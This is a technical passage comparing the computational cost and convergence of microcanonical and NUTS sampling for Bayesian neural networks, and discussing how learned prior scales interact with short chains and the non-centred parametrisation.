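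Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling time is now comparable to training time, once each chain has a good starting point. The published times broadly support them. On the six regression problems, MILE's sampling took between 0.95 and 4 times as long as training. Sampling with the minibatch version took 1.1 times as long as training for the residual network and 2.6 times as long for the language model.

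In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) reports the seemingly incompatible result that NUTS needed about 100 times as many arithmetic operations as variational inference, across three software libraries and a range of network and data sizes. The networks were small, with one to five hidden layers, and ran on an ordinary processor. NUTS took 100 warm-up iterations and 50 draws, and variational inference trained for 150 passes over the data.

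The two results measure different things. Klein compares 150 NUTS iterations with 150 passes, so the factor of 100 is roughly the number of gradients computed in each trajectory. A microcanonical chain computes two gradients per step and runs for a fixed number of steps.

Klein counted operations, whereas the regression comparison measured running time. On the airfoil data, sampling made 120,000 passes in 50 seconds, and training took 37 seconds. Training with early stopping must have made far fewer passes, so sampling presumably took many more operations. The times were close because a network of 400 weights uses so little of the hardware that a pass over the whole data set takes hardly longer than a pass over a small batch.

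Sommer and Rügamer also use a different baseline, comparing sampling with training the same number of networks. For the residual network, training eight networks and running eight chains takes about 17 times as much computation as training one network.

On the residual network, each chain also took about as many operations as an ordinary training run. It ran for 15,000 steps on batches of 512 images, with two gradients per step, which is about 300 passes over the data. The similar operation count is partly a result of the choice of when to stop sampling. Sommer and colleagues recommend giving sampling about half the budget of the initial training, a rule that does not depend on whether the chain has converged.

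Klein's results also show the benefit of NUTS, the more computationally demanding sampler. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units was trained on handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. Its epistemic uncertainty distinguished the clothing from the digits with a score of 0.99 under NUTS and 0.75 under variational inference, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on the digits was about the same with both methods.

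For a model in regular use, prediction takes more computation than sampling. Sampling on the small regression problem leaves 10,000 networks, so each prediction takes 10,000 forward passes, or 1,000 on each of ten processor cores. That is the upper end of the range Sommer and Rügamer give. The residual network has 800 draws. If one gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, making predictions for about 460,000 images takes as much computation as all the sampling.

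Storage is less of a problem, since the 10,000 small networks fit in 28 megabytes and the 800 residual networks in about 36 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer therefore recommend writing nearly every draw to disk, then compressing them into a smaller set that predicts as well. They consider this compression a main research problem, because keeping only every hundredth draw discards information indiscriminately.

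### How much of the posterior a short chain covers

Sommer and colleagues split each MILE chain into four parts and computed R-hat between them. The values were better than for NUTS but well above even the old convergence limit of 1.1. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that starting at trained networks, running briefly and omitting the acceptance test will bias the draws.

A rough calculation suggests that the residual network's chains remain far from the posterior. Each of the 11.2 million weights has a standard Gaussian prior, so a typical prior draw lies at a distance of $\sqrt{11.2 \text{ million}} \approx 3{,}350$ from zero. Nearly all these weights are in normalised layers, where the data carry almost no information about the length of a filter, so typical posterior draws lie at about the same distance. Training starts much closer to zero, with a typical standard deviation of about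 0.02 in the largest layers. In the version without rescaling, each step moves the weights a total distance equal to the step size, which began at 0.015. If the step size stayed near that value, 15,000 steps moved the weights a distance of at most about 225.

Those chains could not have reached the bulk of the posterior, so the draws describe only a neighbourhood of each trained network. This may do little harm to the predictions, because the length of a normalised filter hardly affects the output.

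The final average also weights every chain equally. As with the digit classifier, the drawback is that a region's share of the average depends on how many training runs ended there.

Sommer and Rügamer reply that "no one can guarantee convergence in practice" for networks of this size, and that sampling, too, is an approximation. They judge it by whether it predicts better than the alternatives for the same computation. In their example on the airfoil data, an ensemble needed 35 trained networks to match one chain, and took longer. This standard is reasonable for predictions, which can be checked on held-out data. It is much weaker for epistemic uncertainty far from the data, where there are no test points, and for any quantity defined by the posterior itself, such as a learned scale. Sommer and colleagues warn that a high log predictive density does not guarantee a faithful posterior.

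### Adding learned scales

Neither of the two microcanonical papers includes a network with learned scales, and Sommer and Rügamer's survey mentions none. The minibatch paper uses a standard Gaussian prior throughout. The 2025 paper does the same for its small networks, but sets the prior variance by hand to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 for four of the larger designs. A learned scale would do the further tuning that the paper suggests might help.

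The minibatch paper includes a test on Neal's funnel in ten dimensions, a density that involves no network. It measures the squared error in the estimated second moment, divided by the variance, which for an unbiased sampler is about one over the effective sample size. With full gradients the error was 0.004, equivalent to about 250 independent draws. With four kinds of artificial gradient noise, the rescaled sampler's errors ranged from 0.004 to 0.042, and SGLD's from 0.063 to 0.241. Each chain took a million steps, with the best step size from a grid search against the true second moment. Network chains take 60,000 steps or fewer, and their step size can't be tuned this way because the true second moment is unknown.

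Adding one log σ per layer takes almost no extra computation, but the starting value of σ matters because a short chain could easily stay close to it. Training the scales together with the weights would collapse the scales, so the networks have to be trained with fixed weight decay first. Setting σ to the root mean square of the trained weights gives a starting value that is too low, for the reason given under MacKay's update rule. Starting chains from several values of σ would reveal whether the results depend on the starting value.

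The funnel is more dangerous without an acceptance test, because a chain that enters the neck with too large a step can fail numerically. The minibatch version would reset such steps, which would keep the chain out of the neck and bias σ upwards without a warning like Stan's. Neal found that moving scales and weights together in HMC helped less than he had hoped, because the joint density varies so much between regions. Microcanonical motion probably has the same difficulty. Doubling σ requires all the weights in a layer to grow together, and when there are many weights, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of that growth.

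Updating the scales with Gibbs steps, as Chen and colleagues did, would avoid the unstable steps because σ stays fixed while the weights move. If each round is 100 sampler steps and one Gibbs step, a 60,000-step chain has 600 rounds. That could be enough for a layer with 256 weights, where doubling σ takes about 130 rounds if the weights refresh fully in each one. The residual network's output layer has 5,130 weights and offsets and would need about 2,600 rounds to double σ, but that network's chains have time for only 150.

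Omitting the acceptance test also causes an error that matters much more when the prior scale σ is learned than when it is fixed. Suppose the finite step size makes the variance of $n$ loosely constrained weights too large by a fraction δ. The next Gibbs step then draws a σ² that is too large by about the same fraction, the weights spread out to match, and the following round adds another δ. Only the hyperprior and the random steps in σ oppose this drift, and the random steps get smaller as $n$ grows. Balancing the drift against the random steps shows that the error multiplies the density of σ by $\sigma^{n\delta}$. With δ = 0.1% and 10,000 weights the factor is $\sigma^{10}$, so the density at 2σ relative to the density at σ is about 1,000 times too large. With a fixed scale, a 0.1% error in the variance would hardly affect a prediction.

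The non-centred form is the best candidate for solving these problems together. Where the data are weak, one step size suits all the standardised weights, and an error in their variance no longer pushes σ up or down. The non-centred form also suits the minibatch sampler, whose randomness comes only from the batches. In the centred form, the gradient for log σ depends on the weights and the hyperprior but not on the data, so it has no batch noise, an extreme case of the uneven noise that biases the method. In the non-centred form, σ enters through the likelihood and receives batch noise like any other unknown. Strongly informative data would bring the funnel back at large scales, and the step size would again need tuning for the narrowest region the chain visits.
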